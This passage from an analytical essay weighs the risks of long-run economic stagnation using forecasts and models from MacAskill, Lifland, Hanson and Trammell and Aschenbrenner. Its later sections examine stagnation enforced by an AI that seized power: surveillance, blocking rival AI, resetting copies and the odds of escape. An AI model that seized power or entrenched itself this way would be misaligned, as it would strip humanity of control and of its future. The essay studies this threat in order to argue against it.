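Lifland also asked four other members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. The five forecasts, including Lifland's, ranged from 1 to 10 percent, with a combined forecast of 5 percent. This only weakly supports Lifland's figure, because the group is small and its members often discuss such questions with each other.

### How much of the disagreement comes from AI

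Lifland assumes that transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would prevent stagnation. The estimate then has two parts:

chance of stagnation = chance that transformative AI does not arrive × chance of stagnation without it

Lifland adds MacAskill's 30 percent chance of faster growth to his 3 percent chance of an AI takeover, which implies about a 33 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100. If it doesn't arrive, MacAskill's 35 percent chance of stagnation rises to about 52 percent (35/67). Lifland gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance and stagnation 5 percent, so his chance of stagnation without transformative AI is 25 percent (5/20).

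MacAskill's estimate of 35 percent would have dropped to about 10 percent if he had accepted only Lifland's view of AI, and to about 17 percent if he had accepted only Lifland's view of a world without AI.

Lifland thought a world without transformative AI might avoid stagnation, partly because some countries would try cloning or genetic enhancement. MacAskill had argued that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed about the same. Lifland accepted the rise in effort but suspected that official statistics miss much of the value of software and the internet, and thought true productivity growth might be 5 to 50 times as fast as in 1800. Even the low end of that range would turn measured growth of 1.5 percent a year into 7.5 percent, far more than the missing benefits could explain. World fertility has also fallen faster than the United Nations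 expected. MacAskill's 52 percent is therefore the more believable figure for a world without transformative AI.

### What has changed since 2022

MacAskill now expects much faster change. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. He was studying what would happen if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade.

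He had expected the steady pace of the past hundred years to continue. He changed his mind partly because people who looked closely at particular trends had done better at predicting the pandemic, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that most superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, did not share his new view.

Forecasts of AI progress for 2025 alone were mostly close, though some were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was about 13 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for a hacking test.

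In 2026 AI solved famous problems in mathematics and took on more of the work of AI research. With 74 years of the century left, a 95 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 is now a reasonable estimate. The table shows how that estimate affects the chance of stagnation.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2100 | Stagnation, if 52% likely without it | Stagnation, if 25% likely without it |
|---|---|---|
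| 33% | 35% | 17% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The disagreement over how likely stagnation is in a world without transformative AI now matters much less, because even if stagnation were certain in such a world, its overall chance would be only 5 percent.

But the calculation assumes that people keep transformative AI once they have it. A 2 percent chance that a war or a ban took it away for centuries would add about 2 percentage points to the 2.6 percent. Nobody has carefully estimated this risk, though it may now be about as large as the risk that transformative AI never arrives. A few percent is a fair guess for the total risk of stagnation this century.

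### How a small chance of a very long stagnation raises the average

In his book, MacAskill suggests that a stagnation would last more than a thousand years on average, even if it would very probably be much shorter. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it lasts two centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years:

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

The unlikely case accounts for 1,000 of the 1,180 years in the average. If its probability were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the average would drop to about 300 years. The average therefore depends mostly on a guess about something that has never happened to a literate, industrial world.

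Lifland's average estimate of its length is 600 years, and he gives less than a 2 percent chance to a stagnation of ten thousand years or more. The two estimates differ more when length is multiplied by probability. A 35 percent chance of a thousand years gives an expected 350 years of stagnation, while Lifland's 5 percent chance of 600 years gives 30.

A stagnation that has already lasted a long time will probably last much longer. Suppose that in 90 percent of possible stagnations, progress has a 1 in 200 chance of resuming each year, and that in the other 10 percent it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Nearly all of the first kind would end within a thousand years, so someone living in a stagnation that was already a thousand years old could be about 94 percent sure that it was of the second kind.

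### What could keep progress from resuming

MacAskill accepts that a single country could end a stagnation by restarting progress. If 100 countries acted independently, and each had a 0.1 percent chance a year of restarting progress, one of them would probably succeed within about ten years. If they all shared one culture and succeeded or failed together, the average wait would be a thousand years. He worries that the world is moving towards such a culture, and that a world government hostile to science could prolong the stagnation.

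Lifland replies that countries still differ greatly. A single culture would also have to last for thousands of years, which he considers less than 5 percent likely. He adds that a stagnant world would lack the advanced technology that might let a government enforce such uniformity.

MacAskill's second reason is population decline. A country with fewer people would need a much more unusual culture to restart progress by itself. Lifland thinks the decline could last only if no group kept having large families, which again requires a uniform world. But a group that did might do little research, and even if it did more, growth would take generations to recover.

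The third possibility, which Lifland finds the most plausible of the three, is that repeated catastrophes set the world back. MacAskill, however, puts the chance of a catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology at about 1 percent, and the chance of recovering from one at 95 percent or more. At 1 percent per century, such a catastrophe would happen about once in ten thousand years. Catastrophes could keep progress from resuming only if stagnation made them much more frequent.

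AI has also made a very long stagnation less likely. Even if governments banned AI research, people would still know that AI works, and many of the methods are public. A country that wanted to restart progress centuries later could try to rebuild AI instead of inventing it. Rebuilding the chip industry would be hard for a small population, but probably easier than waiting for the population to grow back.

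### Hanson's pause of several centuries

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Robin Hanson predicts several centuries of economic decline with little innovation, starting in about 40 years. He expects the decline to end after insular groups with large families have rebuilt the population. He gives only a small chance that human-level AI, much longer lives or a deliberate rise in fertility will prevent it.

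In 2023 he estimated how much progress would come first. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* assumes that the pace of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. The economy keeps doubling every 24 years for another 30 years, then shrinks along with the population. However long it goes on shrinking, it produces only as much in total as a growing economy would produce in T years:

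T = D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D)

At a fertility rate of about 1.5 children per woman, the shrinking economy halves every 60 years and produces as much innovation as 43 years at the usual pace. Adding the first 30 years brings the total to 73 years' worth. If the economy halves every 30 years instead, the total is 58 years' worth, and if it halves every 120 years, the total is 92.

Innovation declines gradually in this calculation, although the word "pause" suggests a sudden stop. If the economy halves every 60 years, innovation takes about 200 years to fall to a tenth of its peak. Hanson's start date is therefore the beginning of a long slowdown, which is consistent with Jones's model.

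Hanson wrote that human-level AI would be hard to achieve before the pause. AI progress over the past three years is the best reason to doubt his forecast. He may still be right about what would happen if people lost AI or gave it up.

### Why a long stagnation could end in extinction

During a long stagnation, people would still have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, but their defences would stop improving. Even a small yearly risk becomes large if it lasts long enough:

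chance of surviving = (1 − yearly risk)^years

If extinction risk stays at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of extinction within a thousand years is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that today's risk is 0.1 percent a year, following the economist Nicholas Stern. Other estimates are much lower.

| Source of the estimate | Risk per century | Over 200 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
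|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 9.5% | 18% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Toby Ord, engineered pandemics only | 3.3% | 7% | 29% | 97% |
| MacAskill, upper figure | 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| MacAskill, lower figure | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

The estimates by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord come from MacAskill's notes. MacAskill's estimates exclude AI takeover. Both men were considering a century in which technology advances, so the risk might be lower if technology stood still. Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts pose much less risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts it below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 percent over ten thousand years.

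The average length of a stagnation is a poor guide to the risk of extinction. In MacAskill's example, a stagnation has a 90 percent chance of lasting two centuries and a 10 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years, which averages to 1,180 years. At Stern's rate, a stagnation of that average length would carry a 69 percent chance of extinction. But the chance over two centuries is only 18 percent, so even if extinction is treated as certain in the ten-thousand-year case, the overall chance is 26 percent.

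### How progress could make the world safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero. Catastrophe here means extinction or any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. If technology stops at a level that carries any fixed yearly risk, catastrophe is certain given enough time. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of the work, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short stagnation could substantially reduce humanity's chances of survival.

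Progress could lower the risk by providing better vaccines and ways to detect new diseases. It could also make people rich enough to spend more on safety. In the paper's main simulation:

yearly risk = constant × technology × (share of possible consumption that people keep)²

If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share of what they could, the risk doubles. If they instead consume the same amount as before and spend all the gains on safety, that share halves, and so does the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up a larger share of their potential consumption for safety. The risk first rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

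In the simulation, the risk rises until about 2050 and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely from today. If progress stopped for two centuries at today's risk and then resumed where it left off, that chance would fall to about 53 percent, and a thousand-year halt would lower it to about 24 percent. Skipping ten years ahead would raise the 65 percent chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the simulation's values to make the pattern clear, so these figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

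Slow progress may not be enough either. With the same values, humanity could survive indefinitely only if technology kept multiplying by more than 32 each time the number of elapsed years doubled, for example between year 100 and year 200. In Jones's model with a constant population and a β of 3, it would multiply by only about 1.26, so the risk would fall too slowly, although living standards would keep rising.

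But people could also reduce the risk without new technology, by dismantling nuclear weapons, improving relations between rival countries, or building more vaccine factories using existing designs. If the annual risk of extinction started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the total risk would not exceed about 13 percent, however long the stagnation lasted. Stagnation might make such cooperation harder, though. Hanson suggests in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that economic decline could worsen people's mood around the world and lead to more conflict.

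### Whether slower progress would be safer

The strongest reason to welcome a halt is that inventing new technologies may be more dangerous than living with existing ones. Suppose ten future inventions each carry a 2 percent chance of destroying humanity when people first try it. The total risk is 18 percent, whether the inventions arrive over 50 years or 500. If progress stops for good after the third, the risk is 6 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that if all the risk comes from developing technology, a complete stop is the safest course.

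A temporary stagnation would only delay the dangers of new technology, because people would make the same inventions after it ended, and they would live with the existing dangers in the meantime. A permanent halt would avoid the dangers of new inventions, but that advantage could be lost if living with today's technology were risky enough. At 0.1 percent a year, the existing dangers would add up to an 18 percent risk in about 200 years. The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) therefore concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

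The answer also depends on how dangerous the next few decades would be. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion, argues that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and progress would raise it very high before it fell. Suppose progress would bring a century of 1 percent annual risk before the world became safe, for a 63 percent total chance of catastrophe. A stagnant world with an annual risk of 0.01 percent would take ten thousand years to reach the same total.

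Richer societies also may not become safer. Another commenter, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, points out that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, however rich their citizens are. As Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, arguing that the worst risks probably come from growing technology, not growing consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they have answered him with their newer model, in which better technology directly raises the risk. But they assume that governments balance safety against consumption well, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse the result.

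If governments never do this well, growth could keep making the world more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes a scenario in which the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption. The results are still alarming when the risk rises much more slowly than consumption. In that scenario, stagnation would at least keep the risk from rising further.

Slowing science would also deprive people of better health and higher incomes. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Clancy weighs these benefits against the danger of catastrophe from new technology. He supposes that at some point a "time of perils" begins, in which new technology raises the annual risk of catastrophe, and calculates how high that risk must be before faster science does more harm than good. The threshold is about 17 percent higher if the dangerous period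 starts in 15 years than if it starts next year. At the risk that superforecasters expect, the starting date makes essentially no difference to the return on science.

A government worried about these dangers could hold back research on making viruses deadlier while speeding up work on vaccines. MacAskill similarly wants to slow the most rapid AI-driven change but would welcome economic growth of around 10 percent a year. A shortage of researchers, by contrast, slows work on vaccines as well as weapons.

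## How AI-enforced stagnation differs and how much worse it would be

Undirected stagnation ends once a single society manages to restart research. If Brazil alone did so, other countries could copy its ideas. An AI that enforced a halt would stop Brazil and any other country that tried, which is the main reason to expect AI-enforced stagnation to last far longer.

### Which ways out stay open

| Way out | Undirected stagnation | AI-enforced stagnation |
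|---|---|---|
| One society restarts research | Open, and one success is enough | Closed, because frontier research takes years and large laboratories, which the AI can find and shut |
| Groups with large families grow | Open, but takes centuries | Partly open, because the population may recover but the AI can still keep people from doing research |
| Policy or culture shifts | Open | Closed, because the AI needs neither people's consent nor their work |
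| Genetic enhancement | Open, with a delay of about 30 years | Closed, because the AI can watch clinics and has decades to act before the children grow up |
| A later attempt at AI | Open, and probably the fastest | Closed first, because a rival AI is the greatest threat to the one in power |
| Rediscovery from records | Open while libraries survive | Closed, because the AI can remove the records or forbid people to use them |

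AI-enforced stagnation could also end if the AI broke down or its goals changed, because people could then try every route in the table again.

An AI could nearly halt progress by banning only rival AI, even if it left schools, clinics and laboratories alone. Human research would fade as the population shrank, as it does in Charles Jones's model, and people would lack rival AI, the remedy most likely to help. The AI would have little policing to do, because low fertility would cause the rest of the slowdown. But the population could still recover, so people would have a much better chance of outlasting this halt than one in which the AI also banned human research.

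### How an AI could keep a halt in place

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky named the idea that AI could keep a society stable for billions of years as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He acknowledged in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that he had no in-depth technical report to support the idea.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) try to fill this gap in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They ask whether AGI could run an institution that pursues a fixed goal for millions of years.

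Such an institution has to preserve its goal exactly. A written constitution can't settle every new case, but the institution could store a complete AI mind and consult it about such cases. Computers can also protect the stored mind from copying errors by comparing several copies. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular error, a majority of five copies would contain it only about once in 100,000 cases. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent a single earthquake from destroying them all.

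The AI systems also have to stay loyal to the goal. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this, because the systems must keep learning about the world, and learning may change what they pursue. They suggest often resetting the systems to an earlier version that has passed tests, and starting up an unchanged original to judge difficult cases. The institution could also avoid difficult cases by halting technological progress. Its systems would then have little new to learn, so a halt may be one of the easiest things for an AI to maintain. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because this is compatible with complete stagnation.

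Past regimes often fell to foreign armies or rebellions. Hitler's Reich, which was supposed to last a thousand years, fell to Allied armies after 12. An AI with decisive power would have no foreign rivals, and its soldiers and police would be AI systems that shared its goals. It also wouldn't die of old age, though this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

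Assigning a separate AI system to watch each person all the time could rule out rebellion. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour to rent, or nearly $90,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell 10-fold per decade, watching the same number of people would cost about $7 trillion a year after 20 years, and watching a smaller population would cost less.

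Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an AI would need such close surveillance to stay in power. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space. An AI that enforced stagnation would also have to look for forbidden research, which is more work.

These arguments are about what is possible, not what is likely. They also assume that people set up the institution deliberately, using AI whose goals they know how to control. Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss whether an AI that had seized power could be as stable. Such an AI could use the same methods, but it would have to make sure that its copies and successors shared its goals, a problem people have not yet solved for the AI they build.

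Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* objects that the great powers would first have to agree to create such an institution, which would take something close to world peace. The objection is fair if permanence depends on a treaty, but an AI that seized power would not need anyone's agreement.

The AI would not need perfect control from the beginning either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and the chance halves in each later one. It then has about an 81 percent chance of ruling forever, and more than half of its total risk of losing power falls in the first ten years. People would likewise have their best chance against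 an enforcing AI soon after it took control.

### How long people would wait for an escape

The escape rate is the chance per year that a stagnation ends and sustained progress resumes. The rates here are illustrative, since nobody has observed a worldwide stagnation in an industrial society.

Suppose ten independent societies each have a 0.05 percent chance a year of restarting progress. Together they have about a 0.5 percent chance a year, so the average wait is 200 years. If they all share one culture, the average wait rises to 2,000 years. If an AI enforces the halt and fails on average once in a million years, the wait averages a million years, however many societies there are.

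That last figure depends on how many attempts the AI can stop. Suppose ten societies between them make one attempt every 200 years that would succeed if the AI didn't intervene. To reach that figure, the AI has to stop all but one in 5,000 of these attempts. If it misses one in 50, the average wait drops to 10,000 years.

Catching all but one in 5,000 attempts to restart progress is easier than it sounds, because each attempt would take many years. An AI with a 50 percent chance each year of noticing a forbidden research programme would miss it for 13 years in a row only about once in 8,000 cases. But this assumes that each year's chance of discovery is independent of the others. If people found a hiding place that the AI never checked, they could work there for decades.

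People might also die out before they escape. If both rates stay constant:

chance of escape before extinction = escape rate ÷ (escape rate + yearly extinction risk)

With ten societies and an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of escape is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83 percent. The table also includes two lower risks. The lowest, 0.0001 percent a year, is close to Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters alone, which Finnveden and colleagues cite.

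| Stagnation | Average wait without extinction | Chance of escape at 0.1% extinction risk a year | At 0.01% | At 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent societies | 200 years | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| One uniform culture | 2,000 years | 33% | 83% | 99.8% |
| AI that fails once in a million years | 1,000,000 years | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

If an AI halted progress but did nothing to protect people, they would almost certainly die out before the halt ended. If it removed every danger except natural disasters, they would have a 50 percent chance of surviving until the halt ended. That is better than the 33 percent chance people would have in a uniform culture with a 0.1 percent annual extinction risk, but the wait under the AI would average half a million years.

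Nobody could know the AI's true failure rate in advance. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it fails once in a million years on average, and a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in a thousand. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of escaping stagnation before extinction is about 5 percent. Without the possibility of a hidden flaw, it would be about 0.1 percent.

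### Why a delay costs much less than a permanent cap

A temporary stagnation delays everything that comes after it, whereas a permanent one limits how valuable civilisation can be for the rest of history. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* provides a way to compare the two. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of human civilisation at each moment, which could mean total happiness or something broader. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Temporary stagnation moves the curve to the right, while permanent stagnation lowers it.

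If humanity's future ends at a fixed date, for example when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the cost of a delay is roughly:

cost of a delay = (value per year at the end − value per year today) × length of the delay

Ord's formulas are for small changes, but the same reasoning gives the cost of a permanent cap:

cost of a cap = (average value per year without the cap − value per year under it) × length of the future

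Suppose civilisation is worth 1 unit a year today and would soon be worth 10, and humanity has a million years left, which is about how long a typical species lasts. Without stagnation, the future is worth about 10 million units. A stagnation that keeps the yearly value at 1 for a thousand years reduces the total by 9,000 units, or less than a tenth of a percent. An AI that keeps the yearly value at 1 forever reduces the total by 9 million, or 90 percent. If humanity has a billion years left instead, the thousand-year stagnation still reduces the total by 9,000 units, but the permanent one reduces it by 9 billion.

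The danger of extinction during a temporary stagnation matters much more than the delay. Ord calculates that, in a million-year future, reaching everything a year earlier would be worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. By the same reasoning, a 200-year delay is about as bad as a 1 in 5,000 risk of extinction. But ten societies that face an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year have a 1 in 6 chance of dying out before they escape, about 800 times the risk equivalent to the delay.

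A delay could even be good if humanity is going to destroy itself with some future technology, because it would postpone that destruction as well. In the example, people would gain an extra thousand years at today's level, worth 1,000 units, instead of losing 9,000.

An AI-enforced halt would also be a delay rather than a true cap, unless it lasted for most of the time humanity had left. A halt of half a million years, for example, would take up half of a million-year future but only 0.05 percent of a billion-year one.

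### What would have happened without the AI

Ord points out that a benefit is not really permanent if it would have come later anyway. If one scientist fails to make a discovery, another usually makes it, so the first scientist's success only brings the benefit forward. The same test applies to harm:

loss from the AI's halt = expected value of the future without the halt − value of the future with it

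In the table, a million-year future without stagnation is worth 100, and one that stays at today's level is worth 10. The AI is assumed to keep people alive and enforce the halt for the whole million years.

| What would have happened without the AI's halt | Expected value | Loss from the AI's halt |
|---|---|---|
| No stagnation | 100 | 90 |
| 90% chance of a stagnation that lasts 1,000 years | 99.9 | 89.9 |
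| 90% chance of a stagnation, with a 1 in 6 chance of extinction before it ends | 85 | 75 |
| 3% chance of an endless stagnation | 97.3 | 87.3 |
| 90% chance of an endless stagnation | 19 | 9 |

Even if undirected stagnation is very likely, it hardly reduces the loss from an AI-enforced halt, as long as people would survive the undirected stagnation and it would eventually end. If undirected stagnation is both likely and permanent, the AI takes away little that people would otherwise have had.

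The row with a 3 percent chance of endless stagnation is probably closest to the truth, and even that may be too pessimistic. An AI that could stop all human research could almost certainly do research too, so a world with such an AI would be unlikely to run short of researchers unless people lost the technology or gave it up. Estimates of stagnation in a world without transformative AI, such as the 52 percent implied by MacAskill's figures, are the wrong baseline for judging an AI takeover. They would be relevant if people had been about to ban advanced AI for good, but even then the stagnation would probably end.

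The future might also disappoint for reasons other than stagnation. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future would then be only 10 percent as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2 percent of the value of that best future (20 percent × 10 percent). Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as feasible if humanity avoids catastrophe would gain 72 percent (80 percent × 90 percent), or 36 times as much.

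On these figures, the loss from an AI-enforced halt is smaller than it first appears, because people would have missed most of their potential anyway. But a permanent halt would also take away the chance that free people have to improve their future, so the loss is larger than a comparison with the expected future suggests. MacAskill calculates that raising the future's quality from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best feasible future would be worth as much as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

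Undirected stagnation can be improved in the same way. People could change both low fertility and a ban on research, unlike the lifetime of the Sun. If they have a realistic chance of doing so, they should not treat endless stagnation as the baseline.

Comparing each danger with a baseline can also make two serious dangers look harmless. Suppose undirected stagnation and an AI's halt are both certain, and either alone would keep the future's value at 10 out of 100 forever. Preventing only one gains nothing because the other still holds humanity back, but preventing both gains 90. The small loss in the last row of the table is therefore a reason to work on both problems rather than ignore the AI.

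### When people might be better off under the AI

MacAskill compares a stagnating civilisation to a climber who stops partway up a cliff, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. The climber will tire and fall if he stays there, but will reach safety if he keeps going to the top. An AI that protected people but halted their progress would keep the climber from falling and also from reaching the top.

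Whether AI-enforced stagnation is better than undirected stagnation depends on how likely people are to die out without the AI. Suppose a society that escapes stagnation has a future worth 100, one that dies out gets almost nothing, and one that the AI holds at today's level forever gets 10. At an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, undirected stagnation is worth about 83 with ten independent societies and about 33 with one uniform culture, both well above the value of AI-enforced stagnation.

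The ranking reverses if undirected stagnation has more than a 90 percent chance of ending in extinction. If the extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, the annual chance of escaping stagnation would have to be below about 0.011 percent, or one in 9,000. A world with several independent societies would probably have a better chance than that, especially if people still knew how to build AI.

An AI that protected people but eventually failed could be a closer match. Suppose again that it removes every danger except natural disasters and fails once in a million years. A million-year future under this AI is worth about 33, the same as under the uniform culture, and a billion-year future is worth about 50. Ten independent societies would still do much better.

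Life under the AI might also be better than life today. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that an AI that took over would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. If it shared its medicines and wealth, which it might not do, people's lives could improve even though their own research had stopped. If sharing raised the value of a permanent halt from 10 to 40, the halt would be better than the uniform culture, at 33, but still less than half as good as ten societies, at 83.

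The AI's own civilisation might be valuable too. MacAskill suspects most readers would consider it worse than a human one, but notes that this is a judgement about the quality of the two civilisations. Someone who thinks they are equally good would see much less loss in an AI takeover, even if human development stopped.

The AI might also allow growth within limits. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could resist all change except approved kinds, such as changes people vote for. If the AI banned only engineered viruses and similar weapons, people could still cure diseases and settle other planets, which would hardly be stagnation. A ban on all biological research would prevent new medicines as well as new weapons. The loss depends on how much useful research the AI forbids along with the dangerous kind.

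The best argument for AI control is that undirected decline could end in human extinction. Spears and Geruso illustrate this with a diagram from MacAskill's book in which each stick figure represents ten billion people. Showing everyone still to be born would take five million figures if 10 billion people lived on Earth at any one time for 500 million years, but only three if fertility stayed at 1.66 children per woman forever.

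If an AI kept the population at only 100 million for a million years, about 1.25 trillion people could live to the age of 80, some 40 times as many as the three stick figures represent. But the AI would have to raise births as well as prevent disasters. If it halted technology and left fertility at 1.66 children per woman, the population would shrink just as it would without the AI.

*Depopulation and Longtermism*, an overview of the chapter by Spears and Geruso, describes continued low fertility as at least as likely as any other future. That makes a long decline plausible, but not an endless one. Spears and Geruso don't expect the decline to continue until humanity dies out.

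Human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth. MacAskill thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. An AI that enforced stagnation might prevent this. It could outlast the people it ruled, because an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power if an asteroid impact blocked out the Sun, whereas people would need food. For someone who values a successor species as much as humanity, a permanent halt could therefore be worse than extinction.

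All these comparisons add up value over time, and Ord acknowledges that his framework leaves out any part of morality that does not depend on value, such as personal freedom. People in an undirected stagnation could still try to change their future, even if they failed. Someone who thinks an AI has no right to stop people from trying would reject AI rule even if it made their lives longer and better.
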